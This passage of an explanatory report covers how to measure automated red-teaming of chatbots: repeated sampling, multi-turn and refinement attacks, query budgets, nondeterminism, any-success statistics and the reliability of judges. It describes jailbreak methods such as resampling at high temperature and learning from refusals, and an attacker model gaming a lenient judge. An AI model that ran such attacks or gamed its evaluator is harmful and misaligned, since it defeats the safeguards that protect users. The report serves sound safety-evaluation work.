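Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported success rates against this model of 88% for the best method and below 60% for many of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but plain repetition clearly exceeded the reported rates of many elaborate attacks.

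This result is old, and the conditions favoured repeated attempts. The researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 2.0, a very high value that many products do not let users choose. They also note that many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. About 31% of the requests had succeeded on the first try in the earlier study.

#### Learning from failed attempts

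Repetition was much less effective in a newer experiment with harder targets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses 21 scenarios in which a model does an office task, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets, while an attacker controls part of the text it reads. Code checks most outputs for a specific failure, such as revealing a protected password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for 945 runs in total.

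The attackers had up to 15 attempts in each run. The first attempt succeeded in none of the runs against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. After 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The conference abstract for ICML 2026 gives somewhat higher figures, which the full paper revises.)

To separate the effect of learning from that of extra tries, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller test on three scenarios, with 15 attempts per run. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 when it could see neither. In these scenarios, extra tries helped only when the attacker could learn from them. The test was small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

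The paper's title calls the benchmark "multi-turn", but each attempt went to the target in a new session. In this report's terms, the attackers were refining single messages. The main results therefore show the value of learning from replies, not of holding a conversation.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of conversation separately by letting the target remember earlier attempts. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 runs) to 31.5% (17 of 54) when its instructions were unchanged, and to 14.8% when they correctly described the target's memory. A target that can see a series of failed attacks has more evidence that the next message is also an attack. These results agree with the backtracking experiments, in which the attacker did better when the program deleted refusals from the target's history.

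The memory test covered three scenarios and one attacker, and its attacks relied on planted text. Memory may help more when the attacker asks for information and can build on partial answers. The low rate with accurate instructions could also mean those instructions were poor.

#### Other evidence for and against

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that, with one attempt each, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single messages with the same aims, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. But the comparison favours multi-turn attacks, because a six-turn attempt uses six messages and because the conversations came from groups sorted by how many turns a successful attack had needed.

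*David vs. Goliath* (2026) found a much smaller difference when it trained one AI agent to get another to break its rules. On the hardest tasks, an attacker with up to three turns peaked at 77.4%, and one with a single, potentially longer message peaked at 73.1%. The paper treats these results as similar, which is reasonable because each attacker was trained only once.

An average can also hide which techniques benefit from extra turns. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. For one family of attacks, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 single messages to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other six families together had 9 successes in about 36,000 single messages and 18 in about 34,000 multi-turn attempts. Because all 112 successes came from one technique in one cluster of sessions, the paper draws no general conclusion about multi-turn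 attacks and recommends reporting results by technique.

These studies give good evidence that extra tries help the attacker and that learning from the target's replies can help a great deal. The evidence that the target's memory of the conversation helps is weaker, and in the most direct of these tests that memory hindered the attacker.

### Comparing methods with equal numbers of queries

A fair test would give each method the same number of messages and change only who remembers what. With 20 messages per password, a tester could compare three methods:

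| Method | How it uses 20 messages | What the attacker sees | What the target sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same request in 20 new chats | Nothing | The latest message |
| Refinement | A rewritten request in each of 20 new chats | All earlier attempts and replies | The latest message |
| Conversation | Two conversations of ten turns | All earlier attempts and replies | The conversation so far |

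Comparing repetition with refinement shows how much learning from the target's replies helps the attacker, and comparing refinement with conversation shows how much the target's memory of earlier turns adds. A study that compares only repetition with conversation cannot separate these two effects.

The goals, the attacker model, the judge, and the target's version and temperature must be the same throughout. The attacker should also get the same feedback from the judge in refinement and conversation. Its instructions have to differ a little to specify whether the target will remember earlier messages, but the advice in both sets should be equally good.

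The budget must count every message the target receives, even those the program later deletes. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that CoA's average of 2.7 turns covers only the turns left in the final conversation, so the true number of messages was much higher. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to equal budgets by limiting conversations to five turns and PAIR to five queries.

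The rule for counting successes can also give one method extra tries. When Feng and colleagues scored GOAT's conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, GOAT succeeded on 5.0% of goals if only the last reply counted and 66.7% if any of the first ten replies could count. GOAT always continues to its turn limit, so the target may give a harmful answer at turn three and a harmless one at turn ten. Crescendo, which stops when its judge reports a success, rose only from 48.4% to 56.6%.

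For most threats, it is better to count an attack as successful if any reply is harmful, because a real attacker keeps a harmful answer whatever comes after it. But judging ten replies gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake. If one method can succeed with any of its 20 replies, the methods it is compared with must be scored the same way.

Two methods that send the same number of messages can cost different amounts. The tester should compare methods by number of messages if a provider limits how many users can send. If the attacker's main limit is money, comparing them by the total text processed makes more sense.

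### Choosing where to stop

The simplest way to choose a turn limit is to plot the success rate against the number of turns. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), the success rate rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then did not improve at the fifth. Four turns would have been enough for that attacker and those targets, although the success rate might have risen again after the fifth turn, where the experiment ended.

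Jain and colleagues drew their curve by scoring the same saved runs at earlier cut-offs:

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Opus with ten attempts but slightly less safe with 15. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the table shows how a ranking can depend on the budget. The researchers stopped at 15 attempts to save computing costs, and the overall attack success rate was still rising at that point, so these rates are minimums even for these attackers.

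This way of drawing a curve saves compute, because one set of long runs gives the result for every shorter limit. It works only if the attacker behaves the same way whatever the limit. An attacker told it has five turns may escalate faster than one told it has 15, so the first five turns of a 15-turn run could understate what it would achieve with a five-turn limit.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* points out that a curve of cumulative successes by turn is easy to misread. The curve can never fall, because a goal once reached stays reached. It shows how quickly successes accumulate, but not whether the target becomes easier to break as the conversation goes on. To measure that, a tester should divide the new successes at each turn by the number of runs still going.

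In the 945 runs, the first three attempts produced one success for about every 80 messages, and the last five produced one for about every 180. After three attempts, the easy scenarios have mostly dropped out, so restarting the hard ones may work no better than continuing them. A tester can compare the two options in a pilot test by taking the goals still unsolved after, say, five turns, continuing half of the conversations, restarting the other half, and counting the successes each half produces from the same number of messages.

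Feng and colleagues' results suggest that restarts can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. They trained their attacker against GPT-5.4 and gave it up to ten turns per run. It reached 53.5% of HarmBench goals in one run and 91.8% in at least one of ten runs. Across their main HarmBench tests, half of the successful runs had ended by the second turn, while failed runs lasted 7.6 turns on average. With a long turn limit, an attacker like this uses most of its turns on conversations that will fail anyway. An attacker that builds up slowly, as Crescendo does, needs more turns before a restart makes sense.

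Two curves are therefore better, as in *MJ* (2026). One plots success against the number of turns in a single run, and the other plots it against the number of runs at a fixed turn limit. Both curves depend on the attacker and the judge as much as on the target, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, so a team needs new curves when it changes the attacker or the judge.

The team should draw these curves from a pilot on separate goals and set the limits before the main test. Otherwise it could choose, even unintentionally, the cut-off that makes its own model look best. When it compares two chatbots, it should use the same limits for both, high enough for the more resistant one's curve to level off.

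What a real attacker could do matters more than the curve when setting the budget. If the bank suspends accounts after three refusals, further successes at turn 40 of a test that ignores the suspensions are little evidence of what its customers could do. If anyone can use the chatbot without logging in, a curve that levels off after four turns is a reason to restart sooner, because a real attacker can also restart.

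## Repeating conversations that never run the same way twice

Restarting a conversation helps an attacker only because the new one differs from the old one. This variation also makes a chatbot harder to measure, since a single run shows just one of many ways the conversation could have gone.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four possible tokens. At a temperature setting of 1, the top token has a 64% chance of being picked. At 0.5 its chance rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%. At zero, the software always picks the top token.

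In an attacker loop, the attacker, the target and the judge all make choices like this. A tester can set a *seed*, a number that makes the software repeat its random choices, but this works only if the scores are also the same. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services offer a seed without guaranteeing identical results, because the provider may change the underlying system.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's answers repeatable either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

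The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order stayed the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26. A team that runs its own models can choose the slower version, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't.

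*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies another cause, which affects even requests that a server handles one at a time. Servers often save their calculations for text they have already processed, and reusing them can slightly change the scores. This matters for attacker loops because they resend the earlier conversation at every turn. Judges have the same problem, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that tests using them commonly assume that temperature zero gives repeatable results.

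Finally, a provider can update a model or its software without changing the name that customers use. Repeating a test many times in one afternoon averages out random variation but can't show whether the model has changed since last month.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%.

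Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with a change falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also caused some of the changes. One of the Qwen models gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests.

### How a small difference grows

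Larsen tested single messages, but in a conversation each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so differences accumulate. The most common answer in the Feynman test appeared 78 times in 1,000, which means that two replies would match at most 8% of the time. If every reply varied this much, fewer than one pair of conversations in 2,000 would still be identical after three replies, even with an attacker that always gave the same response to the same text. Some replies vary less, however. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times for 73% of Larsen's requests.

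Most differences in wording don't affect the result, but a few do. Suppose the chatbot guarding the password "marigold" declines in one run by saying that it can't reveal the password, and in another by saying that it can't reveal which flower it is. The second reply gives away that the password is a flower, so the attacker can use its remaining turns to guess flowers, which it might never try after the first reply.

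Russinovich and colleagues measured how strongly a late turn can depend on an early one. They took a three-message conversation that had led Llama-2 70B to use profanity, and used the first word of the reply to estimate the chance that the model would comply with the third message. The chance was 99.9% after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% without the first message. They removed a whole turn from one conversation with an old model, so the result does not show how much a single changed word usually matters.

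### What a replay measures

A tester could avoid the variation by saving a successful conversation and replaying it in one of two ways, but neither measures how likely a new attack is to succeed.

One way to repeat a conversation is to resend the attacker's messages and let the target write new replies. Russinovich and colleagues did this in a transfer test, sending messages from earlier conversations to GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Success ranged from at least 90% on a goal involving election misinformation to almost zero on goals involving hate speech and explicit sexual content. The researchers call these results a lower bound because the old messages did not always fit the new replies. The same mismatch can occur when a tester replays a conversation against the model it came from, since that model may also reply differently.

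The other way is to load the target's old replies too, and have it generate only the last one. Each message then follows from the one before, but the test starts from a point that live conversations may seldom reach. Suppose the chatbot hints at a flower in 20% of live runs, reveals the password in 90% of those, and never reveals it otherwise. The live success rate is 18%, but a replay that starts after the hint succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer trains the chatbot to resist that exact conversation, the replay's success rate may fall to zero while a live attacker still gets the password another way.

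Replays are still useful for checking whether a known failure has survived an update, and they take little compute. To estimate the chance that a new attack will succeed, the tester has to run live conversations repeatedly.

### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that one run succeeds at a particular goal. The run fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. Therefore:

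```
P(at least one success in K runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

| Success probability per run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and applying it to an average across goals gives the wrong answer. In the test with twenty passwords and five runs per password, 30% of the runs succeeded. If every password had been equally easy to get, the attacker would have obtained about 83% of them at least once. It obtained only 60%, because it got some passwords repeatedly and others not at all.

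Russinovich and colleagues' main comparison has the same pattern. They made ten runs at each of 50 goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Besides Crescendomation and PAIR, they tested the Many-Shot Jailbreak (MSJ), which uses one very long message, and the Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA), which prepares its questions in advance. The table gives their results for GPT-4, with a last column calculated from the formula:

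| Method | Average success rate | Any-success rate | Any-success rate if all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | 56.2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 99.4% |
| MSJ | 37.0% | 86% | 99.0% |
| CIA | 35.6% | 82% | 98.8% |

PAIR's 200 successful runs all came from 38 of the 50 goals, where it succeeded about 53% of the time. It never reached the other 12. If its chance of success had been 40% per run on every goal, it would probably have reached all 50.

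PAIR is second by average success rate but last by any-success rate, so an attacker would do slightly better with PAIR than with MSJ on a single attempt but would reach more goals with MSJ over ten. Crescendomation led on both measures, as it did against Gemini-Pro (82.6% and 100%). The researchers also ran Chain of Attack with its default settings, and it scored 22% against GPT-4. Those settings include parallel runs, so the figure is not comparable with either column. All these results are for models that are now obsolete.

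An average of 40% over ten runs can go with any-success rates from 40% to 99.4%. The low end occurs if the attacker always succeeds on 40% of the goals and never on the rest, and the high end if all goals are equally hard. To predict what more runs would achieve, a tester needs to know how success probabilities vary between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models them with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester estimates these from a few runs per goal and then calculates the expected result for a larger number, *N*:

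```
expected any-success rate = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function
```

A curve that matches PAIR's two figures for GPT-4 predicts an any-success rate of about 88% after 50 runs, whereas the simple formula predicts nearly 100%. The 88% figure is only a rough projection because it rests on two data points and the assumption that every goal has at least a small chance of success.

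*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter measure, which counts a goal as achieved only if every run succeeds. The probability of that is *p*^*K*, so even an attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. This is a reasonable measure of an attack's reliability, but usually the wrong measure of a target's safety, because an attacker needs only one success.

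### What ten failures rule out

PAIR's ten failures on each of 12 goals do not show that GPT-4 was safe on those goals. An attack that works 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten failures therefore rule out success probabilities above 26% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success probability |
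|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. Even a 1% probability is high for a popular product, because a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success.

The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval fails here because it calculates the margin of error from the observed success rate, so ten failed attempts out of ten give an interval from 0% to 0%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead of this approximation, which performs poorly near 0% and 100%. For ten failed attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. Its upper limit is slightly above 26% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for error at each end.

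The right number of runs depends on the question. Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, because the most common label among three replies matched the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. Three replies are therefore enough to find out what a model usually does. But red teaming is often a search for less common failures. If a request succeeds 15% of the time, the model usually refuses it, and three tries would miss the failure 61% of the time.

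### Why 500 runs are not 500 observations

Ten runs at each of 50 goals give less information than one run at each of 500 goals. If the first nine runs at a goal succeed, the tenth probably will too, so it adds little.

The *within-goal correlation* measures how alike the results for the same goal are. It is 0 if all goals are equally hard and 1 if each goal either always or never succeeds. The following formula converts the number of runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

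```
effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per goal − 1) × correlation)
               = 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)
               ≈ 91
```

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since the curve that matches PAIR's results implies about 0.46. With 500 independent runs, PAIR's average of 40% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but with 91 the margin is 10 points, so the true average could plausibly be from 30% to 50%.

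More runs at the same goals hardly help:

| Goals | Runs per goal | Total runs | Effective runs at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

A tester who wants an average for harmful requests in general should therefore add goals before adding runs. Repeated runs are still needed to find rare failures and to learn which goals are hard. The calculation treats the 50 goals as a sample from a larger population. If the bank cares only about 50 particular secrets, the choice of goals adds no uncertainty, and the margin of error for an average of 40% falls to about 3 points.

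Comparisons between methods need the same care. Crescendomation's average against GPT-4 was 16 points higher than PAIR's. If all the runs were independent, this gap would be more than five times its standard error, leaving almost no doubt that it was real. With 91 effective runs each, it is only slightly more than twice the standard error. Both methods attacked the same goals, so a better analysis would subtract one method's success rate from the other's on each goal and average the differences. This largely cancels out the variation in difficulty between goals, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

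### When two success rates can be compared

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons have a more basic fault because the two rates estimate different things. They give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure measured survival after two years and the second after three, the comparison would not show that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

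They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing. To define such a quantity, the tester must specify what counts as a success, what wider set of goals the test represents, what the attacker knows and can do, and how repeated attempts combine into one result per goal. The second is *measurement validity*, meaning that the test must measure that quantity. For example, the goals must be truly harmful, and the judge must recognise success.

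Using the same procedure on two systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained one model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing for both. The procedures also don't always have to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different methods for English and French, but it should use one definition of toxicity.

#### One reply against the best of 392

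Their main case is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation. The paper reported that this method had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG took 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to each request, then generated one reply. Generation Exploitation did not change the request, but generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures. A scoring model then selected the most promising of these 392 replies for the judge.

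A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of tries, so we can't use it to judge which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different stages of its search.

To find out whether the settings themselves mattered, the researchers generated 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost none.

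Suppose that at a low temperature, one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does. The average success rate is 20%, but 49 tries at each request will produce a success on only the first. Now suppose that at a higher temperature, the rates are 35% and 5%. The average is still 20%, but 49 tries at each request will almost always produce a success on the first and have a 92% chance of producing one on the second.

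The any-success rate is still a reasonable measure, because someone running an open model at home can generate 392 replies and choose the most useful. The mistake was to compare the result with that of a method that had only one try.

#### Repeating the request

The same arithmetic explains the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues got by sending plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. They conclude that a new jailbreak method scored on its best of many tries should have to beat repetition with the same number of tries.

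Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition at a more ordinary temperature. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests 100 times each at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The any-success rate was 80% with a classifier from Huang and colleagues' paper, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used. It fell to 50% with a language model given more detailed scoring instructions, and to about 42% in an informal check by hand. Repetition can therefore work without an extreme temperature, but the earlier 83% was probably too high.

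Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many tries each had. Against Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 tries, while DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, succeeded on 32% with one try. When both had up to five tries, the rewriting method fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new limit also left the rewriting method with one starting point instead of five, so the number of tries may not explain the whole change. The researchers ran each version only once.

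#### Goals that do not match the claim

The 160 requests in the 83% experiment came from a study that had found models especially vulnerable in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared that category's ten requests with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged one clearly prohibited, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

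Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. If the questions about crime are blunt and those about hate speech are subtle, different success rates may reflect only the wording. The comparison would be more meaningful if both sets represented what users actually ask.

These conditions matter when someone uses rates to claim that one model is safer or one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply them to all red teaming. A tester who wants to show that a failure is possible needs only one convincing example.

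### What to fix, log and report

Before the test, the team should choose exact model versions where the provider offers them, and set the temperature for the attacker, target and judge. The target's temperature should match the real product, even if zero would give steadier results. The team should also fix the number of goals and runs in advance. If it stops running attacks on each goal after the first success, it can still calculate the any-success rate, but the share of successful runs will be a biased estimate of the average success rate.

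Alternating between two chatbots is a better way to compare them than testing one this week and the other next week, because an unannounced update to the attacker or judge will affect both. Repeating a small set of goals at the beginning and end of testing can reveal a large change in either chatbot, though small changes will be hard to distinguish from chance.

Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum records that another researcher would need. For an attacker loop, the most important are:

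- the text of every goal and the reason for including it
- model versions, instructions, temperatures and seeds
- every message and reply in order, including failed calls and retries
- the judge's version, instructions and original scores
- the rule for stopping and for choosing which reply to score

If the target is an agent, Hydari and Iqbal would also record the exact input at each step, along with every tool call and its result. Detailed records also let researchers correct a comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked enough information for a reanalysis.

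The published result should include the average success rate, the any-success rate and the number of runs per goal. The simplest way to calculate a confidence interval is to draw whole goals at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. Drawing individual runs instead would treat runs of the same goal as independent and make the interval too narrow.

If the team tried several attack settings, it should report all of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends giving the gap between the best setting and the average, which shows how typical the best result is. It also recommends giving the share of requests that produced an unsafe reply under at least one setting, which should not be confused with the share that produced one under every setting.

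The most useful addition is a table of successes for each goal. If an attack succeeded in three of ten runs, for example, a reader can calculate that five of those runs chosen at random have a 92% chance of including at least one success, and compare that figure fairly with a study that made only five runs.

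## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Automated red teaming still needs a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge's errors can bias the result even if the team repeats the test many times.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a fixed rule or code check, such as the line of code that looks for "marigold". It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and works well when software can observe success directly, such as a secret string in the reply or an unauthorised payment. It is unreliable when success depends on meaning. For example, some rules count any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so they misclassify refusals that are worded differently.

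A trained classifier sorts text into categories learned from labelled examples. It suits large tests for failures its training covered, such as offensive language. Russinovich and colleagues used two commercial classifiers, from Google and Microsoft, as an extra check on Crescendomation. Neither has a category for misinformation, so they could not replace the main judge. They also measure how hateful or violent a text is rather than whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

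A language model with a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each score, can judge attempts at almost any goal. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of setting up such a judge. They used 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by three people, and measured the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones as a percentage of the scale. GPT-4.1 with one plain rubric was off by 9.8%. Prometheus, an older model fine-tuned for grading, was off by 34.6%. When a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 43.6%. All these models are now outdated, but a capable model with a plain rubric is still a sensible starting point.

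Human judges are best for small numbers of important cases, for harms that take expertise to recognise, and for checking the other judges. Dev and colleagues warn that people also make mistakes, and recommend checking automated judges against subject experts. In their small pilot on essays and biology answers, GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the three non-experts who judged each. A few untrained workers may therefore judge transcripts no better than a model with a good rubric.

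### The same replies under different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the success rate in garak. They ran attacks from 25 of its categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 replies. Every reply was then scored by two judges, garak's own checks, which are mostly fixed rules, and Grok-4.1 with a general rubric. Because both judges scored the same replies, any difference in the success rate had to come from the judge.

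The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was more reliable, the researchers had GPT-5.2 check the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They also tried two more language models and a majority vote:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| garak's own checks | 72.4% |
| Phi-4 | 82.0% |
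| GPT-4o | 85.3% |
| Majority of Phi-4, GPT-4o and Grok-4.1 | 88.1% |
| Grok-4.1 | 89.3% |

Agreement with GPT-5.2 varied widely between categories. In one, called "Misleading", garak's checks agreed with it on only 2% of replies. Reversing all of garak's verdicts would have raised that to 98%, so the two were probably using different definitions of success. In four categories, garak's checks agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did. The best combination, which used Grok-4.1 for the 17 categories where it helped most and garak's checks for the rest, reached 89.9% agreement. Using Grok-4.1 everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15, but switching only the first few categories raised agreement to 81.9% for 15 cents.

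These percentages measure agreement with another language model, so they may favour language models over fixed rules. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes, so its total was six too high. Erez and colleagues also warn that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. That range is the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and it assumes that every disagreement shifts the rate in the same direction. The actual shift is smaller when false successes and missed ones partly cancel out.

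### Panels and checklists

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes. If their errors are independent, a majority does so 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three make the same errors, the figure stays at 10%. In the garak test, the majority vote of three judges would have matched GPT-5.2 on about 94% of replies if their errors had been independent. It matched on 88.1%, slightly worse than the best judge alone, so the three must often have been wrong about the same replies.

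In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tried to make a panel more effective by giving its members different jobs. AMT-X is an attacker loop whose panel consists of a grader, a critic and a defender from three model families. The grader breaks the target's reply into separate claims and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The critic argues against those answers, the defender responds, and the grader revises its answers. After two rounds, a majority vote settles each question. The critical questions are whether the harmful answer is complete, whether it contains real values instead of placeholders, and whether someone could follow its details directly.

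The researchers tested six targets, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on seven goals each, and ran the test three times. When one critical "yes" was enough, between 97.6% and 100% of the 42 attempts in each run succeeded. When all three were required, the rate was between 66.7% and 78.6%. The gap of up to 33 points comes from the definition of success and would exist even if the panel never made a mistake.

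In a pilot with 34 human-labelled replies, the panel caught 19 of 20 real successes (95%) but also counted 5 of 14 failures as successes (36%). Shen and colleagues treat this pilot as a sanity check, not as evidence of the panel's quality. Because the pilot included only 14 failures, the panel's long-run error rate on failures could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

It is also unclear whether checklists make a judge more accurate. In Dev and colleagues' test, splitting the rubric into separate weighted criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. But a language model had written those criteria, and software had tuned their weights on artificial examples, so a short checklist written for one kind of harm might do better. Unlike a single score, a checklist records which requirements for success a reply didn't meet. A team that wants this information should first compare the checklist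 with a plain rubric on labelled replies.

### Crescendomation's second judge

Crescendomation's main judge was GPT-4, whose own safety training sometimes caused errors. Some of its evaluations described the harmful task as completed but still marked the attempt as a failure because the reply broke safety rules. These errors made the target model look safer than it was.

Russinovich and colleagues added the second judge to correct this. It checks the first judge's explanation for contradictions or reasoning distorted by safety concerns, and reverses the verdict if it finds any. They report that this considerably reduced missed successes and introduced far fewer errors than it removed, but they do not give error rates.

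The second judge targets one fault, and most of its corrections change a failure to a success. Because this does little to catch false successes, the researchers also read the highest-scoring replies by hand. A team using any language model as a judge can check for the same fault by searching the judge's "failure" verdicts for explanations that describe a completed task.

### The guiding judge and the final judge

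A judge can have two jobs in an attacker loop. The *guiding judge* scores replies during the conversation to steer the attacker. It needs to be fast and to give partial scores, and a little leniency mostly just wastes turns. The *final judge* produces the verdicts counted in the reported success rate. It can be slower and needs to give only a yes-or-no verdict, but that verdict has to match the team's definition of success.

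Many programs use the same judge to guide the attacker and to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Crescendomation, AMT-X and the framework in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* all do this. In the last of these, a panel of three models gives the attacker feedback after each turn, and the run ends as soon as two of them label a reply harmful.

The attacker may learn to elicit replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the judge does not have the chatbot's password and gives a high score to any reply that presents a word as the password. When the chatbot makes up "sunflower", the score rises, so the attacker asks for more guesses, and the judge soon records a success although the chatbot has revealed nothing. Because the attacker repeats whatever raises the score, including requests that exploit the judge's mistakes, the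 judge's error rate on the resulting replies can be much higher than on ordinary ones.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in AMT-X, where the attacker receives the panel's scores and checklist answers. They describe their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with only the target's replies.

The remedy is to use a separate final judge, preferably from a different model family, and never show its verdicts to the attacker. The loop should also run to its turn limit and save every reply, so that the final judge can score them all once it ends. If the loop stops when the guiding judge first reports a success and the final judge disagrees, the attacker loses its remaining turns, as happened to two of the loops in MT-JailBench. An exact code check can safely both guide the attacker and give the final verdict, if only a real success can trigger it.

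### From the measured rate to the true rate

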